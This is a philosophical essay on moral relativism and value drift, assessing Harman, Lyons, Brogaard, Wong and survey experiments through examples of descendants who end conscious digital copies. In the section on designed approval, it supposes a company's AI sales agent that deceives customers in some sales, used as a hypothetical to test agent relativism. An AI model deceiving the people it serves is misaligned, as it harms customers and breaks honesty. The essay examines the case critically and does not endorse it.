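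Even where an inner judgment is out of place, we can still make other moral judgments. Harman distinguishes what someone ought to do from what ought to be the case. It ought not to be the case that employees of Murder, Incorporated, kill people, because it is terrible that they do. He gives the example of a pacifist who believes it would be wrong for him to take part in killing. The pacifist will not say that soldiers do wrong by fighting, but will readily say that it is bad that they fight. Someone today could take the same attitude to descendants who end copies. Harman also leaves open whether some moralities are objectively better than others. So if his argument succeeds, it limits what we can say descendants ought to do, but we can still say that their values are bad. An agent relativist who thinks that only the descendants' own standard can decide whether their values are good goes well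 beyond Harman.

Such a relativist also has to assume that the descendants have a moral standard. Tilley's 1995 paper shows that this does not follow from the fact that our standard doesn't apply to them. Suppose that a demand is moral because it concerns people's well-being, and that it applies only to those who have some desire that could move them to meet it. Tilley points out that beings with no such desire would be under no morality at all, rather than a different one. If values drifted so far that descendants cared about nobody's well-being, an agent relativist who accepted these two assumptions could neither condemn nor approve of them morally.

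### How descendants can fail by their own standards

Agent relativism is most attractive when people break rules they never had any reason to accept. A banker who charges interest today breaks a rule that was central to medieval Christian teaching on money, but few people think this alone shows that the banker acts wrongly. Our descendants will probably break many of our rules too, for instance about marriage or burial, and it would be strange to hold that against them if they had no reason to accept those rules.

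Descendants judged by their own standards can still act wrongly. They can be weak-willed or hypocritical, or misunderstand what their own principles require. Harman imagines a society in which everyone, including the slaves, accepts hereditary slavery. But other parts of the society's moral agreement, together with the facts, imply that nobody should own slaves, and only a myth that slaves are subhuman hides the conflict. He concludes that the owners ought to free their slaves even by their existing agreement.

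The descendants in the copy example have made no such mistake, because they know that copies are conscious and they have reasoned well. Suppose instead that they forbid ending any conscious mind without its consent, and end copies only because they believe that copies feel nothing. If copies do feel, the practice breaks the descendants' own standard, and an agent relativist can condemn it even though everyone in the descendants' society approves. A present-day critic could then appeal to that standard when arguing with them, much as an abolitionist could in Harman's slave society.

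Harman also describes a second slave society, whose agreement contains nothing that counts against slavery. We can call that society unjust, but he thinks we cannot appropriately say that it was wrong of its members to own slaves. He doubts that many societies could be like this, because treating people differently according to their birth is arbitrary, and people tend to revise attitudes that do not fit together. But habit and self-interest may outweigh this tendency. Slaves can give their owners a reason to accept a wider agreement that includes them by threatening to revolt, which animals cannot do. Copies might be able to exert similar pressure if they could refuse to work, but someone who built copies that never objected to anything would remove that pressure.

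### Choosing who will exist

So far we have taken the descendants and their standard as given and asked only whether they live up to it. But present people can also influence which descendants there will be, and then it is much less clear what an agent relativist can say.

In the earlier choice, automated caretakers in A provide comfort but make most decisions, while people in B run their own affairs, often badly. Suppose that the inhabitants of A would keep the present weights, while those of B would give more weight to autonomy.

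| Who scores the futures | Weights (welfare, autonomy) | Future A | Future B |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who would live in A | 0.6, 0.4 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| People who would live in B | 0.3, 0.7 | 4.8 | 7.5 |

Each population prefers its own future. The people in B give theirs 7.5 and the people in A give theirs 6.6, but this does not show that B is better by 0.9, because the two scores are on different scales. If we multiplied the weights of the people in A by ten, they would give A 66 and B 60. They would still prefer A to B by the same proportion, yet 66 is far more than 7.5. Making each population's weights add up to 1, as the table does, may seem fair, but it would seem just as fair to give each population's preferred future a 10 and the other a 0, and then A and B would tie. Someone could choose between these methods by a standard of their own, as an appraiser relativist would, but the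 fact that each population approves of its own future does not favour either method.

Self-approval rules out some futures but doesn't rank those that pass. If the people in A had the second set of weights, they would wish they lived in B, so A would fail by their own standard. Someone could then make A pass either by letting its inhabitants make more of their own decisions or by making them care less about doing so.

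The same problem arises when Hanson asks whether we are glad that the ancient Greeks did not steer our values towards theirs. Carlsmith replies in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?* that nearly everyone who comes to exist with some values, even values that survive reflection, is glad that the process that created them did not favour different ones. This includes beings who want to maximise suffering, so Carlsmith concludes that, from our perspective, this is "not a good test". Even a small change to the past might also have meant that people alive today were never born, so many of them would be glad that nothing else about it was different, and almost any history would pass the test.

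In another of Carlsmith's examples, a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who cares only about making paperclips. You can divert it to a button that will create Bill, who believes in moral duties. Carlsmith argues that diverting the boulder does not brainwash Sally, because she never existed and so had no values to change. The example also shows why an agent relativist cannot use the descendants' standard to make this choice. Your choice determines whether Sally or Bill will exist, and either one would approve of the choice that created them.

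### Designed approval

People get their standards from evolution and upbringing, which are mostly unplanned, but digital agents may get theirs from a company that has an interest in what they will approve of.

Suppose a company builds a sales agent that accepts a rule against deceiving customers but breaks it in 100 of every 1,000 sales. The agent acts wrongly by its own standard in those 100 sales. The company could train it to stop deceiving customers, or replace it with an agent that accepts no such rule and deceives just as many. According to agent relativism, either change reduces the number of wrong acts to zero, even though 100 customers still lose money after the second.

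Harman's conditions about ignorance and bad reasoning do not prevent this. The new agent may know all the relevant facts, including what happens to its customers, and reason perfectly. Harman makes exceptions only for nonmoral defects, and the agent's indifference to its customers, if it is a defect, is a moral one. His killer from Murder, Incorporated, is a human version of this agent, since the organisation that uses him also taught him to despise outsiders. But people who grow up in such organisations meet others who disagree, and some change sides. If a company could edit an agent's values directly, the agent might be much less likely to do so.

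It matters somewhat whether the company builds a new agent or alters an old one. Carlsmith says in a footnote that current AI training does not look like creating a mind from scratch, and so raises more serious worries about brainwashing than the choice between Sally and Bill. A new agent has no earlier standard, but if the company trained its existing sales agent to give up the rule against deception, the change might be wrong by the standard that agent held before. An agent relativist could take that objection seriously only by counting a standard the agent no longer holds.

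### Leaving populations out of it

The most promising reply is that agent relativism was meant to assess only acts. An agent relativist can say that building the deceptive agent is an act of the company, so if the company's standard forbids building things that cheat people, the company acts wrongly even though the agent does not. Which population should exist is a question about what ought to be the case, and Harman never tried to answer such questions with inner judgments. Agent relativists who give this reply don't have to say that a future full of beings who maximise suffering is as good as any other merely because its inhabitants like it.

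This works as a defence of Harman. But it means that we cannot use agent relativism to judge whether one set of descendants would have better values than another, which people who worry about the future often want to know. They will need another theory, perhaps appraiser relativism or a form of objectivism. Agent relativists also have no distinctive advice for present people about which descendants to create. When present people ask what they ought to do, they are both the judges and the agents, so both kinds of relativist tell them to use their own standard.

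The reply also offers little protection when the builders have bad standards. If the company sees nothing wrong with building agents that cheat people, then by its own standard it does nothing wrong by building them, and the agents do nothing wrong by cheating. An agent relativist can still call the result bad, but only by using that other theory.

Something similar could happen gradually if descendants build successors of their own. Suppose each generation thinks it acceptable to lower the weight that the next one gives to welfare by 0.05, but no more. After six generations, the weight has fallen from 0.6 to 0.3. The first generation would have refused to make the whole change at once, but each generation makes only a change that it considers acceptable. An agent relativist will therefore find no wrong act anywhere in the sequence, unless the first generation's standard also forbade starting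 a process with that foreseeable result.

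## Do present people and their descendants contradict each other?

A present person says it was wrong to end the copy, and a descendant says it was not. According to appraiser relativism, both speak truly. But their claims seem to contradict each other, and contradictory claims cannot both be true. An appraiser relativist therefore has to show either that the claims are compatible or that moral truth works differently from how most people suppose.

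This is awkward for relativists because many of them argue from moral disagreement. Suikkanen's *Moral relativism and moral disagreement* (2024) examines philosophers' claims that cultural differences support relativism and that relativism is implausible because it makes moral disagreement impossible. If both were correct, relativism would rule out the disagreement that relativists use as their main evidence.

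### Lyons's problem

Lyons raised the problem in the 1976 paper "Ethical Relativism and the Problem of Incoherence". In the version given in the notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Alice judges that Claudia's abortion was wrong, and Barbara judges that it was not. Their groups have different norms, and each woman's judgment fits her own group's norms, so both judgments are valid under appraiser relativism. Yet Barbara seems to deny exactly what Alice asserts, and people argue about such cases as though accepting one judgment meant rejecting the other.

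The problem is worse if Alice and Barbara agree. Suppose both condemn Claudia's abortion, but only Alice's principles support the condemnation. If the validity of a judgment depends on the principles of the person making it, then their shared judgment that the abortion was wrong is valid by Alice's principles and invalid by Barbara's. Lyons thinks this is incoherent, because the judgment itself is both valid and invalid. There would be no puzzle if Alice simply had good grounds for a belief that Barbara held on bad ones. The copy example has the same problem if a descendant, carried away by pity, condemns the ending of a copy even though her own standard allows it. She and the present person then make the same judgment, and it seems to be both true and false.

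Agent relativism seems better able than appraiser relativism to explain how people contradict each other. Only the norms of Claudia's group determine whether her abortion is wrong, so Alice and Barbara cannot both be right about it, whatever groups they belong to.

But Lyons points out that an agent may belong to more than one group. If Claudia's religion forbids abortion and her nation's morality permits it, agent relativism seems to make her abortion both wrong and right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of whether she would face a genuine moral dilemma or whether a relativist could find some basis for choosing between the groups. It adds that there is no objective way to divide the world into the right groups, and that which group counts is itself a morally significant question.

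Descendants could easily be in Claudia's position. Suppose the one who ends the copy works for a firm whose whole staff accepts the practice, but also belongs to a family of copies of the same original, whose members have agreed never to end one another without asking. An agent relativist could say that the family's norms take priority, but would need a reason from outside both groups. The agent relativist could instead use the individual's own standard. Sturgeon (1994), in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Relativism*, notes that Lyons himself soon widens the discussion from the norms of groups to those of individuals. The descendant would then have one standard, if her commitments were consistent. But if two employees of the same firm treated identical copies in the same way, one could be acting wrongly and the other not. Many relativists want to avoid this result because they think of morality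 as shared.

Appraiser relativists must deal with Lyons's problem more directly. They can respond in several ways, which differ most clearly in what they imply about someone whose standard changes during her life. Suppose that in 2026 Ines says, "It is wrong to end a conscious copy without its consent." Medicine keeps her alive until 2400, and by then she shares the descendants' standard and thinks the practice is fine. Does she have to take back what she said?

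### Relativism about justification

The philosopher R. M. Hare held that a moral judgment is justified if it follows from reasonable assumptions about the facts, together with general principles that the judge accepts and has not adopted arbitrarily. Someone who adopts a principle after considering all its consequences, and the way of life it represents, has not adopted it arbitrarily. By this test, Alice and Barbara can both be justified, just as two forecasters with different evidence can both be justified when one predicts rain and the other sunshine.

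Lyons accepts this but doesn't think it amounts to relativism. At most one of the forecasters is right about the weather, and an objectivist can say the same about Alice and Barbara. Ines and the descendants may all have reasoned impeccably, but some of them may still be wrong about copies.

Hare replies that we can assess only whether moral judgments are justified, because there is no further truth for anyone to be right about. Lyons doubts that justification makes sense without truth. A forecaster who predicts rain is justified, roughly, if things look to her as they would if rain were really coming. If nothing would count as a moral judgment being true, it is hard to say what a justified judge has evidence for. Hare could answer that justification in ethics only means following from carefully chosen principles. That answer makes sense, but it doesn't help an appraiser relativist who wants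 to say that moral judgments are *true* by a standard.

In 2400, Ines would have to stop making her old judgment because it no longer follows from principles she accepts, but she would not have to admit that she had been unreasonable. Relativism about justification either leaves open the question of whether the judgment was true in 2026 or, if Hare is right, rules that question out.

### "Wrong by our standard"

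On Dreier's theory, the property that "wrong" picks out depends on the speaker's attitudes. Philosophers of language call this kind of view contextualism. In its simplest form, "that was wrong" means "that violated the standard of my group". So when Ines says in 2026 that ending a copy is wrong, she means that it violates the standard of 2026, and a descendant who says that it is not wrong means that it does not violate the standard of 2400. Both claims are true, and they do not contradict each other.

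The drawback is that Ines and the descendant talk past each other. Lyons adds that they would also talk past each other when they seemed to agree. If people in 2700 went back to condemning the practice, they would not be saying what Ines said, because they would be talking about the standard of 2700.

Brogaard (2008), in *Moral Contextualism and Moral Relativism*, argues that people do not use moral words the way contextualism predicts. If John says that female infibulation, a form of genital cutting, is wrong, Mary can sensibly answer, "I disagree. It is not wrong at all." If John says that he is hungry and Mary answers, "I disagree. I am not hungry," she seems not to understand the word "I". Simple contextualism implies that Mary makes the same kind of mistake in both replies, but most people see a mistake only in the second.

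Words that do depend on context, such as "tall", also behave differently from "wrong". Michael Jordan is tall for a man but not especially tall for a professional basketball player. If I know that John is comparing him with men in general, I won't say, "John believes that Jordan is tall, but he is mistaken." But Mary could well say that John is mistaken about infibulation, even if she knows that he is using a different moral standard. And if "correct" means "correct by my standard", then "my moral standards are correct" is true whenever anyone says it, though people sometimes seriously doubt their own standards. A contextualist can reduce this problem by using the speaker's reflective standard, which may differ from the one they hold now.

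In Brogaard's example of retraction, John comes home from a country where infibulation is common and now thinks that it is not wrong. When Mary reminds him that he used to say it was, he answers, "I know. I was mistaken." If contextualism were correct, he should say that he was right both times, because he meant different things by "wrong". Similarly, Ines would have nothing to withdraw in 2400, because her old claim was about the standard of 2026 and is still true. If she says, "I was wrong about copies," a contextualist has to treat her as confused about what she once meant.

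Tying "our values" to a particular time lets present people say that value drift can be a loss. A contextualist gets this result by tying the meaning of "wrong" to the speaker's time, but then present people and their descendants cannot disagree about whether a loss has occurred.

Contextualists might recover a disagreement by looking at how people argue about words. Sodoma (2023) describes two people from very different ways of life who meet and argue, perhaps through a translator, about whether eating animals is wrong, without ever settling it. Sodoma discusses such disputes in connection with metalinguistic negotiation, a dispute about how to use a word. For example, if a park bans vehicles, two officials who know everything about an electric scooter may still argue about whether it is a "vehicle". Ines and a descendant might similarly be arguing about which standard to use for the word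 "wrong".

This gives them something real to argue about. But the question of which standard the word should track looks like the kind that already divided them. If it has one right answer, the objectivist seems to be right, and if the answer depends on who is asking, the original puzzle returns. Even if Ines were persuaded, she would only have accepted a new policy for using the word, which would give her no reason to call her old claim false.

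### One claim whose truth depends on who assesses it

The philosophers Max Kölbel and John MacFarlane have developed a theory of relative truth that avoids this result. "It is wrong to end a copy without its consent" has the same content whoever says it, but its truth can vary with the person who assesses it. Tense offers a partial comparison. On one view of time, "John is hungry" expresses a single content that is true before lunch and false after it. To the world and the time, Kölbel and MacFarlane add a judge, so a moral claim is true or false at a triple:

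⟨world, time, judge⟩

The speaker's situation determines the world and the time, while the judge is whoever is assessing the claim. When Ines assesses her own claim in 2026, she is the judge, with her 2026 standard, and the claim is true. The same claim is false when a descendant assesses it, because the descendant is then the judge. They disagree about one claim, but neither has to call it both true and false.

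Brogaard gives a definition of the resulting kind of disagreement. It is faultless if three things hold:

1. The parties disagree about the truth of a single claim.
2. By each party's standard, that party has the right answer and the other has the wrong one.
3. At least one of them would have answered differently if they had held the other's standard.

A dispute about whether the copy was conscious fails the third test, because adopting someone else's moral standard would not change what one believes about the copy's mind. A dispute about whether ending the copy was wrong passes. But it would also pass if a company had rewritten the descendants' values overnight, so "faultless" here means only that nobody errs by their own standard, not that each side acquired its standard in a respectable way.

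On this theory Ines does have to withdraw her claim. In 2400 she assesses it by her new standard and finds it false, so she should say, "I was mistaken," as John does. This fits ordinary speech much better than contextualism does. But she would have to say the same if someone had drugged her into accepting the new standard, and she would have to return to her old claim if the drug wore off. So her retraction is not evidence that the new standard is better.

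Sturgeon doubts that a relativist can assess other people's views in this way in good conscience. He says that anyone who judges the truth of another person's views by a standard that person rejects had better think their own standard is correct and the other is not. A relativist descendant calls Ines's claim false but denies that either standard is closer to the truth. The descendant could answer that once truth depends on a judge, calling a claim false doesn't imply that the judge's standard is the correct one. This answer is consistent, but it makes "false" a milder criticism than Ines would have taken it to be.

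The theory also complicates claims about knowledge. People can know only what is true, so if truth depends on a judge, the relativist has to say whose standard counts in "the descendants know that ending copies is permissible". The philosopher Jason Stanley raised this objection against a similar theory about the word "know". If only the descendants' standard counts, Ines would have to grant in 2026 that they know something false by her own standard. If only hers counts, she could credit people with knowing moral claims that are false by their own standards. Brogaard suggests on the relativist's behalf that the claim must be true by both standards. Then neither side can credit the other with moral knowledge where their standards conflict.

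Brogaard prefers an alternative called perspectivalism, which keeps the single content and the judge but makes the speaker the judge by default. On this view, Ines's utterance in 2026 was true. When she says in 2400, "What I said was mistaken," her new standard applies, and this is true as well. Brogaard reconciles the two by separating the truth of an utterance from the truth of what someone now says about its content. Someone who said "John is a firefighter" before John retired spoke truly, but it doesn't follow that John is a firefighter today. Similarly, Ines takes back the content of her old claim, although her old utterance remains true.

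One advantage of perspectivalism is that it explains why people should assert what is true by their own standard. If truth depends entirely on the assessor, it is unclear why Ines's standard should matter more than a descendant's when she decides what to say in a letter to the future.

### Disagreement in attitude

Another response is to locate the conflict in what people want. Even if Ines and a descendant make compatible claims, Ines wants copies to be safe from being ended without consent, and the descendant wants to be free to end them. In *Foundations for Moral Relativism* (LibreTexts), Velleman discusses the Kikuyu and the Mbuti, two peoples who disagree about how to treat young women. Velleman calls this a practical disagreement and holds that, according to relativism, the two peoples are not disputing the truth of any claim.

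Lyons objects that moral attitudes rest on moral beliefs. Ines disapproves of ending copies because she believes that it is wrong. If she believes only that the practice violates the standard of 2026, and the descendant believes only that it does not violate the standard of 2400, it is hard to see why these beliefs should produce conflicting attitudes. The MIT notes answer with an example about taste. A person can decide that "peanut butter is disgusting" means only that she dislikes it and go on disliking it, and her attitude still seems opposed to that of someone who loves it. But the notes also suggest that moral attitudes may be more fragile, since people might disapprove less if they came to think that their disapproval reflected only their group's norms. Lyons's objection has less force against Prinz, who holds that judging something wrong already consists in having a sentiment.

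Sturgeon describes a theory, close to one that A. J. Ayer proposed, in which people who share basic principles can have beliefs that contradict each other, while people with different basic principles conflict only in attitude. On this theory, Ines could contradict her neighbours but not the people of 2400. Sturgeon notes that none of the relativists he mainly discusses, including Wong, wants to adopt it.

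Practical disagreement across time is one-sided, because people can affect what happens to their descendants but cannot change what their ancestors did. In 2026 Ines can want the copies of 2400 to be safe, and she may be able to help protect them, for instance by helping to write a charter for the machines that will run them. The descendants want something that her success would prevent, so the two sides are in conflict even though they never meet. When descendants look back at an engineer of 2026 who refused to end a copy, they may think the refusal was silly, but they cannot change it, so they have no practical conflict with the engineer.

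If the disagreement lies only in attitude, Ines's change of mind resembles changing a will. A woman who wanted at twenty to be buried at sea may want at sixty to be buried in a churchyard. She has to change her instructions, but she needn't say that her earlier wish was false. Ines would likewise stop supporting the charter. If she also said that she had been mistaken, anyone who explained the disagreement by attitudes alone would have to explain what the mistake was.

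Some relativists don't think relativism involves disagreement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Carol Rovane holds that relativism concerns separate moral worlds, whose truths have no logical relation to one another, though nobody could embrace both worlds. Velleman holds that communities even construct different types of action. The descendants might have no such action as "ending a copy without its consent" and talk only about "closing a draft". They would then not be denying what Ines says. This could describe people 10,000 years from now well, but it fits the near future poorly, because each generation grows up with the one before and usually understands what its elders object to. Rovane also accepts that people may be unable to teach or learn across moral worlds, so it is unclear how anyone could have argued Ines into the later standard.

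### Whose standard do ordinary people use?

Much of this debate relies on claims about how people ordinarily talk. Lyons, for example, appeals to a conviction shared by philosophers and everyone else that only one of two conflicting moral assertions could be right. In *The moral universalism-relativism debate*, Quintelier, De Smet and Fessler (2013) tested what people outside philosophy think, and whether they judge by the agent's or the appraiser's standard.

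In the first experiment, 991 people, mostly from the United States and India, read about two cargo ships. On Mr. Johnson's ship, everyone thinks that depriving a drunken sailor of food is an appropriate punishment and nobody thinks that whipping is. On Mr. Williams's ship, it is the other way round. The law governing each ship allows both punishments. Each officer gives a drunken sailor five lashes, and participants said whether this was morally permissible. Of the 984 who judged both cases, 602 said it was permissible for Williams, whose shipmates accept whipping, and 454 said so for Johnson.

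Participants also read remarks by sailors on one ship about the whipping on the other, and said whether the remarks were true. A sailor from Williams's ship says that Johnson's whipping was permissible, which fits the speaker's standard but not Johnson's. A sailor from Johnson's ship says that Williams's whipping was permissible, which fits Williams's standard but not the speaker's. Someone who calls only the remark about Williams true follows the agent's standard, and someone who calls only the remark about Johnson true follows the speaker's.

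In the second experiment, 653 people in the United States each read one of three stories. One was a revised version of the whipping story. In another, extraterrestrials kill a child for being ugly, on one planet where everyone values life and on another where everyone values only beauty. In the third, people put their ageing parents in an expensive care home, in a country where custom requires this or in one where custom requires looking after parents at home. The table shows how many participants varied their answers with someone's standard.

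| Story | Judged the act by the agent's standard | Judged the remark by the agent's standard | Judged the remark by the speaker's standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whipping (first experiment) | 17% | 14% | 8.4% |
| Whipping (second experiment) | 21% | 20.4% | 12.1% |
| Killing a child | 21.1% | 22.3% | 27% |
| Care of parents | 62.1% | 64.2% | 3.7% |

Most of the others gave the same verdict on both acts. In the story about killing a child, 70.9% said the killing was wrong on both planets. Participants who gave a relativist answer in one case were more likely to give one in another, so these answers don't look like mere confusion. In the first experiment, 37.9% of those who judged the whippings by the agent's standard also judged the remarks that way, compared with 14% of all participants.

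The high figure for the care of parents is weak evidence for agent relativism, because someone who thinks people everywhere should care for their parents in the way the parents expect would give the same answers. That is a single principle applied in different circumstances, like Harman's example of driving on the left in England. The whipping story has a milder version of this problem, since a sailor who joins a ship where everybody accepts whipping may have accepted the risk.

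The questions about remarks also cannot identify participants who think of truth as Kölbel and MacFarlane do. Such a participant would judge both remarks by her own standard. If she objected to all whipping, she would call both false, and Quintelier and colleagues would classify her as a universalist, someone who thinks the same moral principles apply to everyone. The last column therefore measures something closer to contextualism and may understate how many people are appraiser relativists of some kind.

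Quintelier and colleagues do not conclude that either kind of relativism is more common. In the story about killing a child, they suspect that some participants treated the killer as another judge of his own act, which would mean that these apparent agent relativists were actually appraiser relativists. The findings do undermine the assumption that everyone who uses moral language competently is an objectivist. A philosopher who rejects relativism because "we" all talk as objectivists now has to say who "we" are. But the findings can't show whether moral truth is relative. A majority could be wrong about that, and some relativists propose that people should adopt relativism whatever they now believe.

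People's answers may also depend on what they want others to think of them. In one part of *Signaling (in)tolerance* (2024), participants gave different answers about whether morality is relative when they tried to make a good impression on someone who agreed or disagreed with them. Merely telling participants that such a person would evaluate them had no effect.

An experiment by Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues, which Quintelier and colleagues describe, comes closest to the case of distant descendants. Participants read about a man who killed his son for being unattractive, and about two people who disagreed over whether this was wrong. Participants were less inclined to say that one of the two must be mistaken if one came from another culture, and least inclined if one came from another planet. Descendants in 2400 might seem just as foreign, but the experiment did not test views about people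 from other centuries, and people may be less willing to excuse their own descendants than someone from another planet.

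## How does Wong limit which moralities can be true?

Neither appraiser nor agent relativism, as defined so far, rules out a moral standard because of what it permits. If everyone on a planet values only beauty, someone there who says it is right to kill an ugly child is correct on either view. Wong's pluralistic relativism is meant to avoid this result. It allows several conflicting moralities to be true, but only if they meet universal constraints that come from human nature and the purpose of morality. Wong set out the theory in *Natural Moralities* (2006) and returned to it in *Moral Relativism and Pluralism* (2023).

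### Ambivalence and plural values

Wong's argument starts from an experience he calls moral ambivalence. Someone in a serious moral disagreement sees that the other person is being reasonable, and becomes less sure that their own answer is the only right one. Wong had this experience while growing up in a Chinese American family in the Midwest. His mother told him she did not understand the American obsession with happiness. She thought fulfilling one's responsibilities to others, above all to family, mattered most. Half of him agreed with her, and the other half wanted to be free to pursue happiness.

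Wong and his mother both valued contentment and family, but they disagreed about which should come first. According to Christopher Gowans's 2007 review of the earlier book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Wong thinks ambivalence typically has this structure, and the shared values help each person see the other as reasonable. Wong concludes that there are several basic moral values, none of which reduces to the others. If they all reduced to pleasure, for example, he and his mother would only be disagreeing about how to produce the most of it.

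There could be many values but only one true morality, if one ranking of those values is correct and most people have failed to find it. Wong accepts that bias explains many moral disagreements. For instance, successful people often forget how much help they had, so they find it easy to believe that everyone deserves whatever they earn. But he denies that such mistakes explain every important disagreement. To defend this view, he needs an account of what could make one ranking better than another, and he looks for it in psychology, anthropology and evolutionary biology.

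### What morality is for

In *the pluralist*, an interview with Marshall, Wong says that morality has two functions. One is to promote and regulate cooperation between people without relying on force. The other is to bring some order to the conflicting motives within each person. In *Natural Moralities* he describes the second function more broadly, as promoting individual flourishing.

Wong compares moralities to bridges. People invented bridges, but they can't build a good one in just any way, because it has to carry traffic and the available materials have to bear the load. More than one design may work, such as a stone arch or a steel suspension bridge. The materials of a morality are human beings. They have physical needs, social needs and a need for knowledge, and natural selection has given them both selfish and altruistic motives.

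A universalist may object that a morality could work well and still be false, just as a false religion might help people live together. Wong does not recognise any further fact that a morality must match to be true. Someone who thinks there is such a fact will reject his theory before reaching its constraints.

### Deriving the constraints

The constraint of reciprocity is based on the strength of self-interest. Cooperation often requires sacrifice. Most people will make some sacrifices for others, but if they contribute year after year and get nothing back, self-interest will lead them to stop. Force could keep them contributing, but morality is supposed to secure cooperation without it. So every adequate morality needs a norm of returning good for good. Societies can differ on what counts as a fitting return. One may expect adult children to take in the parents who raised them, while another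 may expect them to pay taxes towards pensions.

A second constraint protects personal relationships. To flourish, people need what Wong calls effective agency, which is the ability to set reasonably clear priorities among their ends and to plan and act with a reasonable chance of achieving them. This requires an effective identity, which includes self-esteem and the ability to balance the different sides of oneself and to work out what social norms imply. People develop these traits largely through those who care for them early in life. An adequate morality must therefore support relationships like those in a family and allow people some partiality within them. If parents had to treat their own child exactly as they treated every other child, few children would get the attention they need to become capable adults. Wong uses this argument against liberals such as John Rawls. He thinks a morality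 centred on individual rights needs strong communities to produce people who can make use of those rights.

The third constraint, accommodation, comes from persistent disagreement. Even people who share a tradition interpret its values differently and rank them differently when those values conflict, and the facts do not always settle who is right. If people could cooperate only with those who agreed with them, cooperation would soon break down. So every adequate morality must give some value to staying on constructive terms with people one seriously disagrees with.

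In the interview, Wong adds a constraint he calls "justifiability to the governed". Under it, a society may not justify subordinating some people's interests by appealing to falsehoods, such as the natural inferiority of a race or the natural incapacity of women. He argues that morality evolved culturally as a largely voluntary way of cooperating, which people can accept without force or deception.

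This last derivation is weaker than the one for reciprocity, because a myth that everyone sincerely believes can hold a society together for centuries without much force. Wong therefore has to claim not only that morality promotes cooperation, but that it promotes cooperation among people who have not been deceived. A critic may suspect that this is already a moral ideal rather than a finding about what moralities do.

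### Two moralities that pass and one that fails

Wong's main example compares moralities centred on relationships with moralities centred on personal autonomy. The first kind includes Confucian ethics, the Ubuntu ethics of southern Africa and the ethics of many Native American peoples. The second kind is more familiar in the modern West. Wong illustrates the contrast with the film *A Great Wall* (1986), in which a Chinese American family visits relatives in China. The daughter of the Chinese family learns about privacy from her American cousin, and then objects when her mother reads her mail. The mother is baffled that she should need permission to know what is going on in her daughter's life.

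Moralities centred on relationships and moralities centred on autonomy can each include the other's values. The early Confucians Mencius and Xunzi wanted ministers to speak frankly to rulers, but did not say that ministers who did so should be protected. Wong told Marshall that Confucians today can add a right to free expression, because a whole society benefits when people can criticise the powerful. Someone whose morality centres on autonomy might defend the same right by arguing that individuals are entitled to speak their minds. The two would agree about most cases, but they could disagree about speech that damages trust within a community, which someone with a relationship-centred morality has more reason to restrict.

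Both kinds of morality can meet the constraints. Children who care for ageing parents return a good they received, and so do citizens who respect the rights of those who respect theirs. Both kinds can also support families and make room for disagreement. Wong cites Confucius's remark that harmony is not the same as agreement. After studying the best versions of Confucianism and of some Western ethics, Wong concludes that neither is in error, though he says he is not sure he has fully understood the matter.

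One example of a morality that fails is that of an imaginary valley where a few families own the reservoir. Everyone accepts that the other families must repair the irrigation channels every spring and that the owners owe them nothing for it. They think this is fair because they falsely believe that the workers are born unable to plan ahead. The workers' children move to a new dormitory with new carers every month, so that they will become attached to the valley rather than to any particular person. Anyone who questions these customs has to leave.

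If the owners began paying the workers a fair share of the harvest, the valley's morality might satisfy reciprocity. But it would still justify the workers' low position with a falsehood, deprive their children of lasting relationships and expel anyone who disagreed. The owners would have to change all of this before the morality could be true, even though nobody in the valley objects to it.

### When is a moral statement true?

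Under Wong's theory, the norms that a group comes to accept "establish the truth conditions for moral statements as made by its members", but those truth conditions are subject to the universal constraints. Where the constraints leave a choice, it depends on the group's own priorities among values, which Wong calls local criteria.

Suppose the daughter in the film says, "My mother ought to have asked before opening my letter." If she speaks as a member of a group that gives grown children a strong claim to privacy, her statement is true. If the mother denies it as a member of a group in which parents share responsibility for everything in a child's life, her denial is also true. But if the mother's group let her read the letter only because it believed women cannot manage their own affairs, the norm would rest on a falsehood, and the group's acceptance of it would not make her denial true.

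Wong's theory is therefore closer to appraiser relativism than to agent relativism. The relevant norms are those of the speaker's group, so the American cousin can truly say that his aunt did wrong, although she did nothing wrong by her own group's norms. But it is not pure appraiser relativism, because a speaker's norms count only within the universal constraints. An owner in the valley who says that he owes the workers nothing speaks falsely, whoever assesses the statement.

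Wong rejects Harman's link between obligation and motive, and doesn't think it irrational to lack a moral motive. He requires only that a morality's reasons can motivate human beings in general, since otherwise the morality could not serve its function. So one can truly say that Harman's hired killer ought not to kill the bank manager, even if the killer will never care.

Suppose that our great-grandchildren give the claims of family far more weight than we do, and read each other's mail without asking. Their morality and ours could both be true. We could still say truly, by our own norms, that they were wrong to read the mail, but we could not say that their morality as a whole was false. If they adopted the customs of the valley, we could also say that their morality as a whole was false, without relying on our own priorities.

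### How common is ambivalence?

Gowans doubts that many people experience the ambivalence Wong describes. People may grant that their opponents are reasonable in some respects, but few see this as a reason to doubt that their own view is uniquely correct. Perhaps they should doubt it more, but Gowans expects any argument for this to use the same considerations that support pluralistic relativism. Ambivalence would then be a consequence of accepting the theory rather than a reason to accept it.

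Experiments give Wong some support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites studies in which people were more inclined to think there was an objective answer about robbery than about abortion. They were also more inclined to think so when they held a belief strongly or thought most people shared it. This suggests that many people treat some moral questions as having more than one acceptable answer, though it doesn't show that they feel torn, as Wong did after talking to his mother.

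In his 2023 book, Wong argues that both relativists and non-relativists should be less confident. Most people know little about other moral traditions, and they tend to favour their own groups and to see members of other groups as all alike. Strong intuitions do not make up for this. Euclid's axioms, for example, once seemed unshakable truths about physical space, but mathematicians now treat them as one hypothesis among several.

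None of this assumes relativism, so Wong avoids the circularity that Gowans describes. But people who doubt their morality because they know little about the alternatives should learn about them, and Wong acknowledges that what they learn could lead them to universalism. Ambivalence supports relativism only if it persists once people understand both sides well. Wong reports that his did, but it is hard to know how many other people's would.

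Gowans thinks the theory doesn't need ambivalence. He takes its central argument to be that facts about human nature and circumstances limit what could serve morality's functions but don't single out one morality. Someone who has never felt ambivalent could accept that argument.

### One principle applied in different ways

A universalist might accept everything Wong says about human nature and still deny that there are several true moralities. A single principle can require different acts in different places, as in Harman's driving example. It can also permit either of two acts, such as reading one's children's mail or leaving it alone, in which case a parent who feels ambivalent has simply noticed that both are permissible.

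Gowans reports that Wong appeals to local criteria. Two groups may face the same circumstances and still rank family and privacy differently because they have different values.

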